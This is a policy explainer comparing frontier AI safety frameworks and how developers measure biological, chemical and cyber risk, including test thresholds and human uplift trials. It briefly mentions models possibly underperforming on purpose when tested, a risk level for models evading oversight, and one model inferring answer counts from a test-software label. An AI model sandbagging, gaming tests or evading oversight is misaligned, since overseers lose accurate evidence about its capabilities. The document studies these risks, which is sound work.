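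Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

SB 53 leaves more to the developer. Its main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models exceed a compute threshold. Each company must publish a framework that explains how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assesses its models against them, uses outside evaluators and manages the risks of using models internally. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death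 or serious injury, it must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

SB 53 obliges a company to follow its own published framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but does not prescribe a test or a threshold. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, explains this approach as a response to two risks: acting early may entrench ineffective rules, and waiting may leave society exposed. The law lets companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies some means of checking it. It has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

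The weakness is that a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one. If a company publishes "we will add safeguards at a score of 60%", the state's lawyers can check whether it did, but "we will add safeguards when risk is significant" gives them very little to check. *Trust but Verify* lists the level of detail in the frameworks among the implementation choices California still faces. The best-known company policies also may not be the legally relevant documents. Anthropic, for example, describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and handles SB 53's requirements in a separate compliance framework.

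### How companies describe a dangerous capability

OpenAI tracks a capability most closely when the resulting danger meets five criteria. The capability must have a plausible route to severe harm, and that harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. People must also have been unable to cause the harm in the same way with the tools of about 2021. Finally, OpenAI must be able to measure the capability with tests that closely track the potential for harm.

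The last criterion means that measurement partly determines which dangers the framework covers. OpenAI places nuclear and radiological capabilities in a lower "research" class, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information. A severe danger could stay in that class because no good test for it exists. For capabilities in this class, OpenAI promises more research and, in some cases, extra precautions, but not the full set of thresholds.

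Each tracked category has two capability thresholds. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI first runs automated tests with indicative thresholds set in advance. A score above an indicative threshold is evidence that the model has reached a capability threshold, but the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, judges whether it has. The panel considers the results and how reliable the tests are. It can then decide that the model has or has not reached the capability threshold, or request a "deep dive" such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on safeguards.

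Outsiders cannot reconstruct that judgement from the policy alone. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the policy does not detail the capability tests. The policy describes what a High model could do but does not give the scores that would suggest a model can do it.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level. Its published framework did not yet specify the safeguards a Critical model would need. Constantin (2026) had reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a revision was under way. Later that month, in September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for the structured safety arguments it thinks developers should have to produce before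 continuing a frontier training run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify these guidelines.

Anthropic has moved further away from fixed tests. Early versions of its policy specified, for example, that testers should use 1% of compute for elicitation and leave a sixfold buffer before a dangerous capability. In October 2024 the company replaced these figures with general requirements, because it did not think the science could support a precise buffer. It also stopped naming its evaluations in advance. It argued that predefined tests might miss new dangers or be too strict, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

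Anthropic's current policy has four thresholds, which cover help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Cyberattacks have no threshold, although Astra's Critical designation was for that danger. For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans beside what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under the industry recommendations, a developer should make "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm is unlikely. This lets a developer use whatever evidence is best at the time, but Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good assessment.

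The difference in wording is easiest to see for AI systems that speed up AI research, where two of the companies give numbers. One of Anthropic's tests for automated research is a doubling of the rate of progress. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the rate would make it 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic would also have to find it plausible that automation had caused much of the doubling and that the trend pointed to further acceleration.

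OpenAI's corresponding Critical level requires an improvement equal to a whole model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. A "superhuman research-scientist agent" would also qualify. Google's version gives no figure and requires only progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". A company whose models had doubled its rate of progress could therefore have met Anthropic's definition but not OpenAI's speed threshold. Whether it met Google's would depend on what "substantially" means.

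Numerical thresholds still require judgement, because the developer has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI. Anthropic revised its definition in July 2026 after discussing whether it should count if AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes, and decided that it should not. The company wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize."

### Early-warning levels

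A capability threshold is of little use if a developer learns only after release that a model has crossed it. Google therefore sets an alert threshold slightly below each of its critical capability levels, which describe the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along a foreseeable path. The alert threshold is based on test results, expert assessments and other evidence, and should give Google notice if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment.

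Version 3.1 (April 2026) added tracked capability levels for harm that would be significant but not severe. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, found that version 3.1 was still the newest edition in late September, and counted five critical levels and two tracked ones. One tracked level concerns CBRN weapons. The other concerns models with enough situational awareness and ability to evade basic oversight that Google could not rule out their undermining human control.

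After an alert, Google investigates how close the model is to the critical level before deciding whether to add safeguards. If it concludes that the model is still far from that level and the risk remains acceptable, it may move the alert threshold instead. This is reasonable when a test turns out to be easier than expected, as many benchmarks have, but an outsider would need to know why the threshold moved to tell a correction from a change made for convenience.

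The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI use a similar arrangement in their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* of July 2025. A red line marks an intolerable outcome, and a yellow line is an early-warning indicator before it. Models below the yellow line are in a green zone and can go into routine use with monitoring. Models in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and controlled release, and developers should suspend development or deployment of models in the red zone. The risk analysis considers the setting in which people use the model and the source of the threat as well as the model's capabilities, so the same test score can lead to different zones.

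The laboratory applied the scheme to existing models in its first technical report, also from July 2025, and found that none had crossed a red line. For biological and chemical risks, however, it could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone, and it thought firmer conclusions would need more detailed threat modelling. A framework with coloured zones still needs a rule for models that the evidence doesn't clearly place in one zone.

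### Who measures, when, and what follows

Under all three company policies, the company tests its own models and decides what the results mean. OpenAI brings in outside testers when it judges that a release warrants deeper testing and suitable testers are available. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that must cover its models' capabilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk. Its policy requires outside review when a report covers models past the automated research threshold and the public version omits important information, or when the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust requests a review. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, values the reports' transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. A similar review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the tracked levels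 but criticises the policy for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

Companies sometimes do more than their policies require. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on independent external testing for each of its three misuse dangers. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that provides a secure environment for on-site work. The assessors examine the model's alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems, so much of their work concerns control indicators rather than the capability scores that decide whether a threshold applies. Companies can end such arrangements more easily than they could escape a legal duty.

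Most testing takes place before public release, but a model can be dangerous earlier if employees use it for research or someone steals it. The policies cover this earlier period unevenly. OpenAI's policy covers internal agents that substantially extend what AI can do. Google requires a decision on the remaining risk before "high-risk" internal uses, such as automating AI research, but only for its misalignment and AI research levels, so crossing a biological or cyber level would not trigger the same review. Anthropic gives itself 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater misalignment or automated research risks than those it has already analysed.

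What a company does after a model crosses a threshold also depends on other companies. Google and OpenAI measure several dangers against a fixed point in the past, such as a world without generative AI or the tools of 2021. This keeps small increases in risk from adding up unnoticed, as they could if each model were compared only with the last. But Google may argue that its own release adds little risk because a rival's model is already available with weak protections. OpenAI may relax its safeguards after a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that it acknowledges the change publicly, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic commits to delaying a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its main competitors have contained the risk and its own safeguards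 are weaker than theirs. It does not promise unconditionally to follow its industry-wide recommendations.

### One danger in three forms

The laboratory helper example shows how much these frameworks leave undecided. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model would help a novice make a dangerous virus.

NIST's profile recommends that developers write a test plan before building a highly capable model, periodically evaluate whether the model could provide dangerous CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear) help, check its training data for such information, and set a minimum standard for approving release. Developers can follow all of these recommendations while choosing the test, the standard and the response to failure themselves.

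The EU's rules make assessing this risk a legal duty. The Code covers the risk that a model significantly lowers the barriers to making or using such weapons. The developer has to test for this with realistic elicitation, estimate the risk, compare the result with its risk tiers and, in most cases, let independent evaluators test the model too. It cannot skip the assessment or release a model whose risk it has found unacceptable. The Code does not specify how far the barriers must fall for the change to be significant, or which test results belong in which tier.

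OpenAI instead defines its High threshold by what the model would have to do, which is to give someone with basic relevant training "meaningful" help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. This specifies the user, the outcome and the baseline, so it is the easiest of the three to turn into an experiment. But it includes no figure for "meaningful", and a trial whose comparison group used today's internet would not exactly match the 2021 baseline.

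The trial by Hong and colleagues comes about as close as any to the required experiment, but its result would still need a judgment under each of these texts. A developer following NIST would compare the trial's uncertain 1.4-fold improvement with a standard it chose itself, and one following the Code would place the improvement in a tier it defined itself. OpenAI's panel would have to decide whether 1.4 was meaningful, and whether to act on the best estimate or the upper end of the range.

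## How are biological and chemical risks measured?

OpenAI made a judgement of this kind in September 2026, when it assessed its model GPT-6 Astra and concluded that the model's biological and chemical capability was High but not Critical. It published the results in a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safeguards that developers release alongside the model. The card gives the test scores and thresholds that the Preparedness Framework leaves out, so readers can see how OpenAI used measurements to judge the feared harm.

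### Help for novices with known threats

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. OpenAI assumes that one of a novice's main obstacles is learning to work in a "wet lab", where people handle living cells and liquids. Much of that skill is tacit, meaning people learn it through practice and seldom write it down. If the assumption is right, a model that can work out why an experiment failed would make up for some of the experience novices lack. OpenAI therefore uses four tests of troubleshooting and tacit knowledge.

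The Virology Capabilities Test comes from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with a picture, and lists four to ten statements. The model must select all the true statements and no false ones.

ProtocolQA takes published laboratory procedures, inserts a serious error, describes the failed result and asks how to fix it. OpenAI removed the answer options, which makes the test harder and more realistic. This change probably has a large effect on scores. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that Grok 4.20 scored 79% on the original multiple-choice version, the same as the human baseline. Astra, a newer model, scored only 41% on OpenAI's open-ended version.

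OpenAI built the other two tests from material that is not online, so that models could not have seen the answers in training. For the tacit knowledge test, it worked with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific on questions that would be obscure to anyone without hands-on experience or contacts in the field. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote down 52 procedures they had used themselves, then wrote three questions about each, based on realistic mistakes.

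| Test | Questions | Expert baseline | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | With refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 | 36 virologists, average 22.1% | 31% (about the 80th percentile) | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 19 scientists with PhDs | 54% (80th percentile) | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | Experts' most common answers | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
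| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 12 scientists with PhDs | 36.4% (80th percentile) | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column adjusts for refusals, because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions and a refusal could hide an ability. The adjustment decides the result only on the tacit knowledge test, where Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused 16. If refusals count as wrong, Astra falls below the 80% threshold. It passes if enough of them count as correct, or if they are excluded, since it got 86% of the questions it answered right.

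Three of the four adjusted scores were above their thresholds, and OpenAI treated Astra as High "precautionarily", saying that further laboratory studies might change its conclusion. OpenAI thinks that the tacit knowledge test may be saturated and TroubleshootingBench nearly so, and is considering retiring both. That would leave only two tests, with one score above its threshold and one below.

The thresholds also depend on which experts took the tests. Astra's unadjusted scores on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench are only seven points apart, but it fails one and passes the other because the experts did much better on ProtocolQA. With 12 experts, the 80th percentile is roughly the third-best score. A different group of 12 could have moved the threshold by several points, though this probably would not have changed Astra's result.

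A larger problem is that the High threshold concerns what a novice could do with the model, but none of the four tests involves a novice. They compare the model with experts, and no calculation connects 31% on the virology test to a change in a novice's chance of success. In the electricity example's terms, OpenAI has identified a likely bottleneck and found tests related to it, but has not estimated how much the model eases it.

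### Help for experts with new threats

A model reaches the Critical threshold if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or could complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. OpenAI lists creative ideas and the design of new pathogens among the likely bottlenecks. It can't test these skills by having a model design a dangerous pathogen and then building it, so it tests related skills on harmless biology for which laboratory measurements already exist.

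In each of the four current tests, the model predicts measurements that it hasn't seen:

- The adeno-associated virus (AAV) test uses a virus that gene therapists rely on to carry genes. The model sees 5,000 variants of the virus's outer shell with measurements of how well each one assembles, then predicts the results for 1,100 more.
- The SHP2 test uses a well-studied human protein. The model sees the effects of about half of 411 small changes to it and predicts the rest.
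- The cell-entry test uses unpublished measurements of how well proteins from three bat coronaviruses work with cell receptors from various mammals. The original experiment used particles that could not reproduce.
- The phage test uses a virus that infects only bacteria. The model follows 30 days of evolution in the laboratory and predicts which mutations will appear next.

| Test | Scoring | Indicative threshold | Astra's best score |
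|---|---|---|---|
| AAV | Agreement between predicted and true rankings (1 is perfect) | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| SHP2 | Share of the variation that the predictions explain | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Cell entry | Composite score | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Phage | Penalty for giving low probability to mutations that appeared (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Astra crossed none of the thresholds. Where OpenAI had trained the model to refuse such work, it also tested a "helpful-only" version without that training, and the table shows the better result. On the AAV test, a simple method based on ESM-2, a freely available model trained on protein sequences, scores 0.288. Astra's score was about three-quarters of the way from that baseline to the threshold, but no better than the 0.529 scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

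These thresholds have a weaker basis than those for High. OpenAI set them by asking experts what they should be, rather than by measuring how well experts perform. For the three newest tests, it combined a survey of 14 outside specialists with internal discussions, and it calls the results preliminary. For the phage test, it also considered how well a method based on previously observed mutation patterns would do. An expert has little evidence for choosing between thresholds of 0.60 and 0.70 on the SHP2 test, because nobody knows what score would make a model useful to someone designing a pathogen.

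The tests also cover only part of the Critical definition. All four measure how well a model predicts biological measurements, and none measures whether it can come up with creative ideas or run an engineering project on its own. OpenAI plans to cover more routes to harm. For now, some of the evidence on whether Astra can work without human help comes from SecureBio, which tested it before release with the production safety filters switched off.

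SecureBio asked the models to rebuild published biological AI systems from their papers. Astra's helpful-only version reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was also the first model SecureBio had tested that could design workable proteins within the limits on time and computing power. Its results on question-based tests were less impressive. It set a record of 57.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, but did about as well as its predecessor on a test about human pathogens and six points worse on another biology test. If this pattern continues, developers who rely on question sets could conclude that progress has slowed even as models get better at carrying out whole projects.

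SecureBio also tested whether models could get around the checks that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders. Astra's average score was almost the same as its predecessor's (0.728 against 0.726), but one of its answers was the first to receive full marks. A result like this can be hard to see in an average, yet it matters because an attacker needs only one plan that works. Experts who reviewed the answer had doubts about its efficiency and reliability, so it may not work in practice.

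Two of OpenAI's older Critical tests show how hard it is to build a good proxy. In one, the model had to identify the one protein out of five that would bind to a target. Astra scored 0%, while random guessing would average 20%, so the score can't be a simple measure of biological knowledge. OpenAI retired the test after finding, among other problems, that some versions of the model had worked out the number of correct answers from a label in the test software. The other test graded models' DNA sequence designs using another AI model's predictions, so a high score might have meant only that the two models made the same mistakes.

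### Acting on what cannot be ruled out

Google's threshold is worded more directly in terms of risk. A model reaches CBRN uplift level 1 if it gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios" and this adds expected harm on a severe scale. The tracked level below it covers less severe harm with the same actors and scenarios. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* explains that the company chooses scenarios in which the model could plausibly give an attacker meaningful help.

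A test result alone cannot show that expected harm has risen, so Google must also use judgement. In October 2026, it could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached Google's critical level for biology. In its report on the model, Google assesses the critical and tracked levels separately and adds more fixed tests and outside testing. It also considers whether the model recognised the tests or deliberately underperformed, since either would make a low score less reassuring.

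Other developers have reached their thresholds in the same way. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied its AI Safety Level 3 protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop CBRN weapons. According to the *ChatGPT agent* system card, OpenAI treated that product as High capability although it lacked definitive evidence that the product could give a novice meaningful help.

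In practice, companies act when their tests can no longer show that a model is below a biological threshold, rather than waiting for proof that it has crossed one. This is sensible because false reassurance could lead to many deaths, but it makes the result depend on the quality of the tests as well as on the model. A developer with poor tests might apply safeguards to a model that doesn't need them, or might mistake a pass on an easy test for proof of safety. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg ask how Anthropic reached its conclusion about Opus 4 and whether existing evaluations provide strong evidence either way.

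Another drawback is that the tests used to rate a model High are of little use after that decision. Astra's score on the virology test was well above the 31% threshold, but a score of 32% would have counted in the same way. OpenAI has no intermediate level that would trigger stronger safeguards as a model goes from slightly useful to very useful for novices. The next level is Critical, which concerns experts and new threats.

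### What happens when people use the models

In the easiest uplift trials to run, participants only write a plan. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) describes a trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students, in which access to GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. On a ten-point scale, accuracy rose by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, and neither difference was statistically significant.

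In Anthropic's trials, participants plan how they would acquire a biological weapon, with or without a model, and graders score the plans. In early 2025, Anthropic found that novices did somewhat better with a model, but that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, notable uplift in later trials contributed to the stricter protections for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic used the same kind of trial to conclude that a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, did not need these protections, though it published little about why it set the threshold where it did.

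More recent trials have included people with more training. In a 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4.5, participants with doctoral-level training did 1.97 times as well with the model as with the internet alone on a paper-based virus reconstruction task. In a 2026 trial for Claude Mythos Preview with 33 biologists, those with a model earned 64% of the available marks and those with only the internet earned 37%. The graders did not consider any of the plans fully workable. A plan can earn many marks and still contain a fatal error, so a 1.7-fold improvement in marks may mean a much smaller improvement in the chance of success, or none.

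The fourfold gain in accuracy in *LLM Novice Uplift* comes from eight sets of biology problems with known answers. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest set. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI, so the researchers could compare each person's results under both conditions. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and each usually did a single long task either with or without AI. The 95% confidence interval for the overall gain runs from 2.63-fold to 6.87-fold, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

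Novices with AI did better than experts with only the internet on three of the four problem sets that both groups attempted. The comparison favors the novices, because they had ample time and the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question. About 90% of the participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards. This figure is a kind of control indicator, and a discouraging one, though it reflects the participants' own impressions.

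The strongest evidence on physical work comes from a laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which the research organisation Active Site ran over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Very few people in either group completed all three core tasks, but success varied widely between tasks. In cell culture, which meant keeping human cells alive and growing, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 80% and 63%. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner. Few people in either group assembled DNA or produced the virus.

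The researchers planned the trial expecting 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. In a companion study, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Both groups expected AI to more than double the success rate, and their predictions were far too high even for participants without AI. Risk models depend on the same kind of expert estimate, usually for tasks that nobody will test experimentally.

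Because few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The pooled estimate, a 1.4-fold improvement with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, narrows the range of plausible effects. A gain as large as the one on computer tasks would therefore be surprising, at least for these models and users.

### How high test scores fit with modest laboratory gains

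Part of the explanation is that a question set measures whether someone gets the answer right within a limited time, while participants in the laboratory could keep trying for weeks. Suppose that a novice with a model always gets a certain step right, while a novice with only the internet gets it right a quarter of the time. On a test, the model makes the user four times as accurate. But if novices can make eight independent attempts in the laboratory, the one without the model has a 90% chance of getting the step right at least once (1 − 0.75⁸). The model then raises the success rate only from 90% to 100%, and mainly saves time. These figures are invented, but the cell culture results show a similar pattern, with a moderate difference in success and a clear difference in speed.

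Saving time still matters to a real attacker. Someone who needs eight attempts uses more materials, has more chances to be caught and may give up. Measuring only who finished would leave out these differences, which is a good reason to record intermediate steps, as Hong and colleagues did.

In the DNA assembly task, the main problem seems to have been that the models suggested wrong sequences and materials. The AI group asked for their first materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Repeated attempts can't explain the results, since most people in both groups never succeeded.

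Test questions also include details that a novice might leave out. A virologist writing a troubleshooting question gives the relevant details in the correct technical terms, but a novice whose cells are dying may not know which details to mention. Many participants also didn't use the models' full abilities. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a picture, although interpreting images is part of the virology test. In *LLM Novice Uplift*, models working alone often outperformed the novices using them. The score a model gets on its own may therefore be closer to what a skilled user could achieve with it than to what a typical novice achieves.

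However, people who used the models more heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model, possibly because watching someone handle cells teaches technique better than reading instructions.

The results may also weaken OpenAI's assumption that tacit knowledge is the bottleneck. The researchers had expected cell culture to be hard because it depends heavily on tacit skills, such as keeping samples sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Yet more than half of the people without AI managed it. DNA assembly was much harder, and the difficulty the researchers describe lay largely in choosing the right fragments and reagents, an analytical problem that people can work on at a computer. Tests of tacit knowledge may therefore measure help with an obstacle that persistent novices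 can often overcome without AI.

This makes the trial less reassuring about current models than it first appears. Its participants used models from mid-2025, which made errors in sequence analysis that later systems are likely to reduce, so the trial may understate the effect of AI today. Hong and colleagues point to specialised biology models that already make fewer of these errors, and they advise against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial's tasks were also easier than a real attempt would be. They were separate and simplified, and participants were given a working laboratory, so even those who succeeded had not shown that they could obtain materials, set up a laboratory and run a whole project.

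OpenAI would learn more about its High threshold from a repeat of the trial with current models than from another set of questions. The Critical threshold needs a different trial, because none of the studies described here measured how much a model helps experienced scientists in a physical laboratory.

### Chemical, radiological and nuclear tests

OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds cover biological and chemical threats together, but all the tests in the Astra card are biological. OpenAI prioritizes biology because a biological attack could do more harm, and it uses the biological results as indicators for the whole category, so a model that is High in biology also gets the High safeguards for chemistry. If a model became dangerous in chemistry first, no test would detect it.

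How likely that is depends on how closely the two abilities rise together, and there is little public evidence on this. xAI runs a separate chemistry test, the chemical part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. Grok 4.20 scored 90% on it, up from 83% for Grok 4, against a human baseline of 43%. Its score on the biological part rose from 87% to 91%. Both scores rose, but the question sets are similar and both models were already near the maximum score. Within biology, the two models scored almost the same on the Virology Capabilities Test (55% and 54%), while their scores on reading scientific figures rose from 29% to 66%. Because scores on different biological tests can change by such different amounts, they are an uncertain guide to chemical ability.

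xAI cautions that the human baselines probably understate what a specialist in the exact subject would score. In response to its biological and chemical results, the company added filters that block requests for restricted knowledge in both fields.

Numerical results for radiological and nuclear dangers are rarer still. xAI uses only the biological and chemical parts of WMDP for its CBRN assessment, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's capability thresholds leave out radiological and nuclear dangers. The July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares developers' tests, has ten CBRN entries for Anthropic. Eight are about biology, and the other two are expert red-teaming exercises with no subject given.

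Google's assessments also cover radiological and nuclear risks, and rely mostly on expert judgement. According to the AI Agent Index, a database of information about AI agents, Google assessed Gemini 2.5 Pro using public question sets and a qualitative review. The review found that the model could produce detailed technical knowledge about biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. By November 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed evaluations for Google's uplift level that covered all four CBRN dangers (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear).

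### Specialised biological tools

Company thresholds apply mainly to general-purpose models, but biologists also use AI tools trained on biological data, such as ESM-2. These tools can't guide a novice through a failed experiment, so troubleshooting tests don't measure their risk. Their risk depends on whether they can predict or design something dangerous for someone who already knows how to use the output. OpenAI's Critical tests come closer to measuring this ability.

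General models can also operate these tools. In the phage test, OpenAI gave Astra access to three families of biological models. In the AAV test, Astra received ESM's numerical descriptions of each virus variant, so its score of 0.528 reflects both models. A developer that tests a general model without such tools could underestimate what a skilled user would achieve with both. The developer of a biological tool could also underestimate its risk, because a new general model could make the tool more dangerous even if the tool hasn't changed.

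In *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Lee (2026) sets out an "if-then" framework for the research organisation RAND. The framework identifies hazardous capabilities that these tools might gain, defines risk thresholds for them and links each capability to a policy response that governments can prepare in advance. Lee argues for this approach because no existing mechanism ties safeguards to specific advances in these tools, and current rules adapt too slowly when a new capability appears.

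## How are cyber risks measured?

A cyberattack happens entirely on computers, so testers can give a model real software and see whether it breaks in. If it breaks into an up-to-date web browser, it has produced the same kind of exploit an attacker would use. By contrast, testing whether a novice can make a biological virus takes a laboratory, weeks of work and a harmless substitute for the dangerous step. Cyber testers also don't have to estimate how much a written answer would help someone do work by hand, and when the model carries out the whole attack itself, its user's skill hardly matters.

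Cyber tests are also cheap to repeat, a computer can check most of the results, and the software's developers can fix any flaw the model finds. A high score on a good cyber test is therefore closer to the feared harm than a high score on any biology test. But a break-in does damage only if someone targets a victim who fails to stop it.

### The stages of an attack

Most attacks have several stages. The attackers study the target, find a way in, spread from the first computer to more important ones while avoiding detection, and steal, encrypt or destroy something. The way in is often a vulnerability, a software flaw that lets someone do what the designers did not intend. Code that takes advantage of the flaw is called an exploit. A flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about is called a zero-day, and it has no fix.

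To decide which stages of an attack to test, Google DeepMind (2025) analysed more than 12,000 real attempts, from 20 countries, to use AI in cyberattacks. It sorted them into seven typical kinds, including phishing and malware, and looked for the bottleneck stages where AI could most change the cost of an attack. It then built a benchmark of 50 challenges that span the attack chain, whereas most other tests cover fewer stages.

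| Kind of test | What the model has to do | Stages covered | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag tasks | Solve a self-contained puzzle to recover a hidden piece of text | Usually one skill at a time | Linking the stages together |
| Exploit-development benchmarks | Turn a known flaw into a working exploit | Building the way in | Finding the flaw, and everything after entry |
| Simulated networks (cyber ranges) | Get from a first foothold to a goal deep in a network | Spreading and reaching the goal | Usually the first entry and an active defence |
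| Expert-led trials on hardened software | Find and exploit new flaws in widely used products | Finding and building the way in | Using it against a victim |

Capture-the-flag tasks are the oldest of these, and Cybench consists of them. The November edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes how Google used them. To test whether a model could attack on its own, Google used three sets of puzzles, at undergraduate, graduate and professional level. To test how much a model would help a human attacker, it used eight challenges covering reconnaissance, making tools, using tools and operational security (staying hidden).

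These tasks now work mainly as a screen for weaker models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company retired its capture-the-flag set, which models had saturated, and another test it had used for the High threshold.

Exploit-development benchmarks are harder, and the same score can mean different things on different benchmarks. ExploitBench consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the grader checks how many of 16 milestones the model reaches across five attempts. A model that reaches the last one, running code of its choice, gets full marks for that flaw. A model that reached eight milestones on every flaw would score 50% without writing a complete exploit. ExploitGym, which has 869 challenges, gives no credit for partial progress, so a score of 50% would mean more than 430 working exploits. ExploitGym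 also rejects an exploit that relies on a different flaw from the assigned one, which makes sense for measuring a specific skill, although an attacker could use either flaw.

Automatic grading is not always reliable either. SEC-bench Pro tests whether models can find flaws without being given a description of them. The version OpenAI used had 183 flaws. OpenAI concluded that the public grader could not accurately determine whether a model had found the right flaw, so it added a second AI agent to audit each solution.

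### How OpenAI judged Astra

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can, without human help, find zero-days of every severity and build working exploits for them in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is that it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a goal. Hardened targets have extra layers of protection, so one flaw is seldom enough to compromise them.

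On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it tightened its internal controls on that basis. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI said it believed Astra met the threshold. The second statement is stronger than any that biology tests have supported. In biology, developers have mostly acted because they could not show that a model was safe.

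Astra's ExploitBench score was the simplest piece of evidence, but also one of the weakest. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, but the flaws were public and it may have read about them in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one from memory and used it to break in. The score therefore reflects both skill at writing exploits and knowledge of published flaws.

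To separate the two, OpenAI built a new set of 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far less text. While working on these flaws, Astra also discovered two previously unreported ones and used them in an exploit. That discovery is better evidence than the score, because the training data could hardly have included a worked example of a flaw unknown to the software's makers.

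Still, twenty flaws in one component of one browser say little about "many" systems. Two other tests widened the range:

- SRE-Bench asks models to work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. Its 262 tasks come from 19 programs written privately for the test, which makes memorisation unlikely. Astra solved 99.2% of them within four attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%.
- Sandbox Bench has 22 targets modelled on software inside OpenAI's own systems, and all but one of the flaws were zero-days. Astra broke 10 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one.

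On Sandbox Bench, Astra succeeded against four of the five runtimes (programs that run other programs) but only five of the 14 file-reading components. A single success rate for the whole set would therefore depend heavily on how many targets of each type the designers included.

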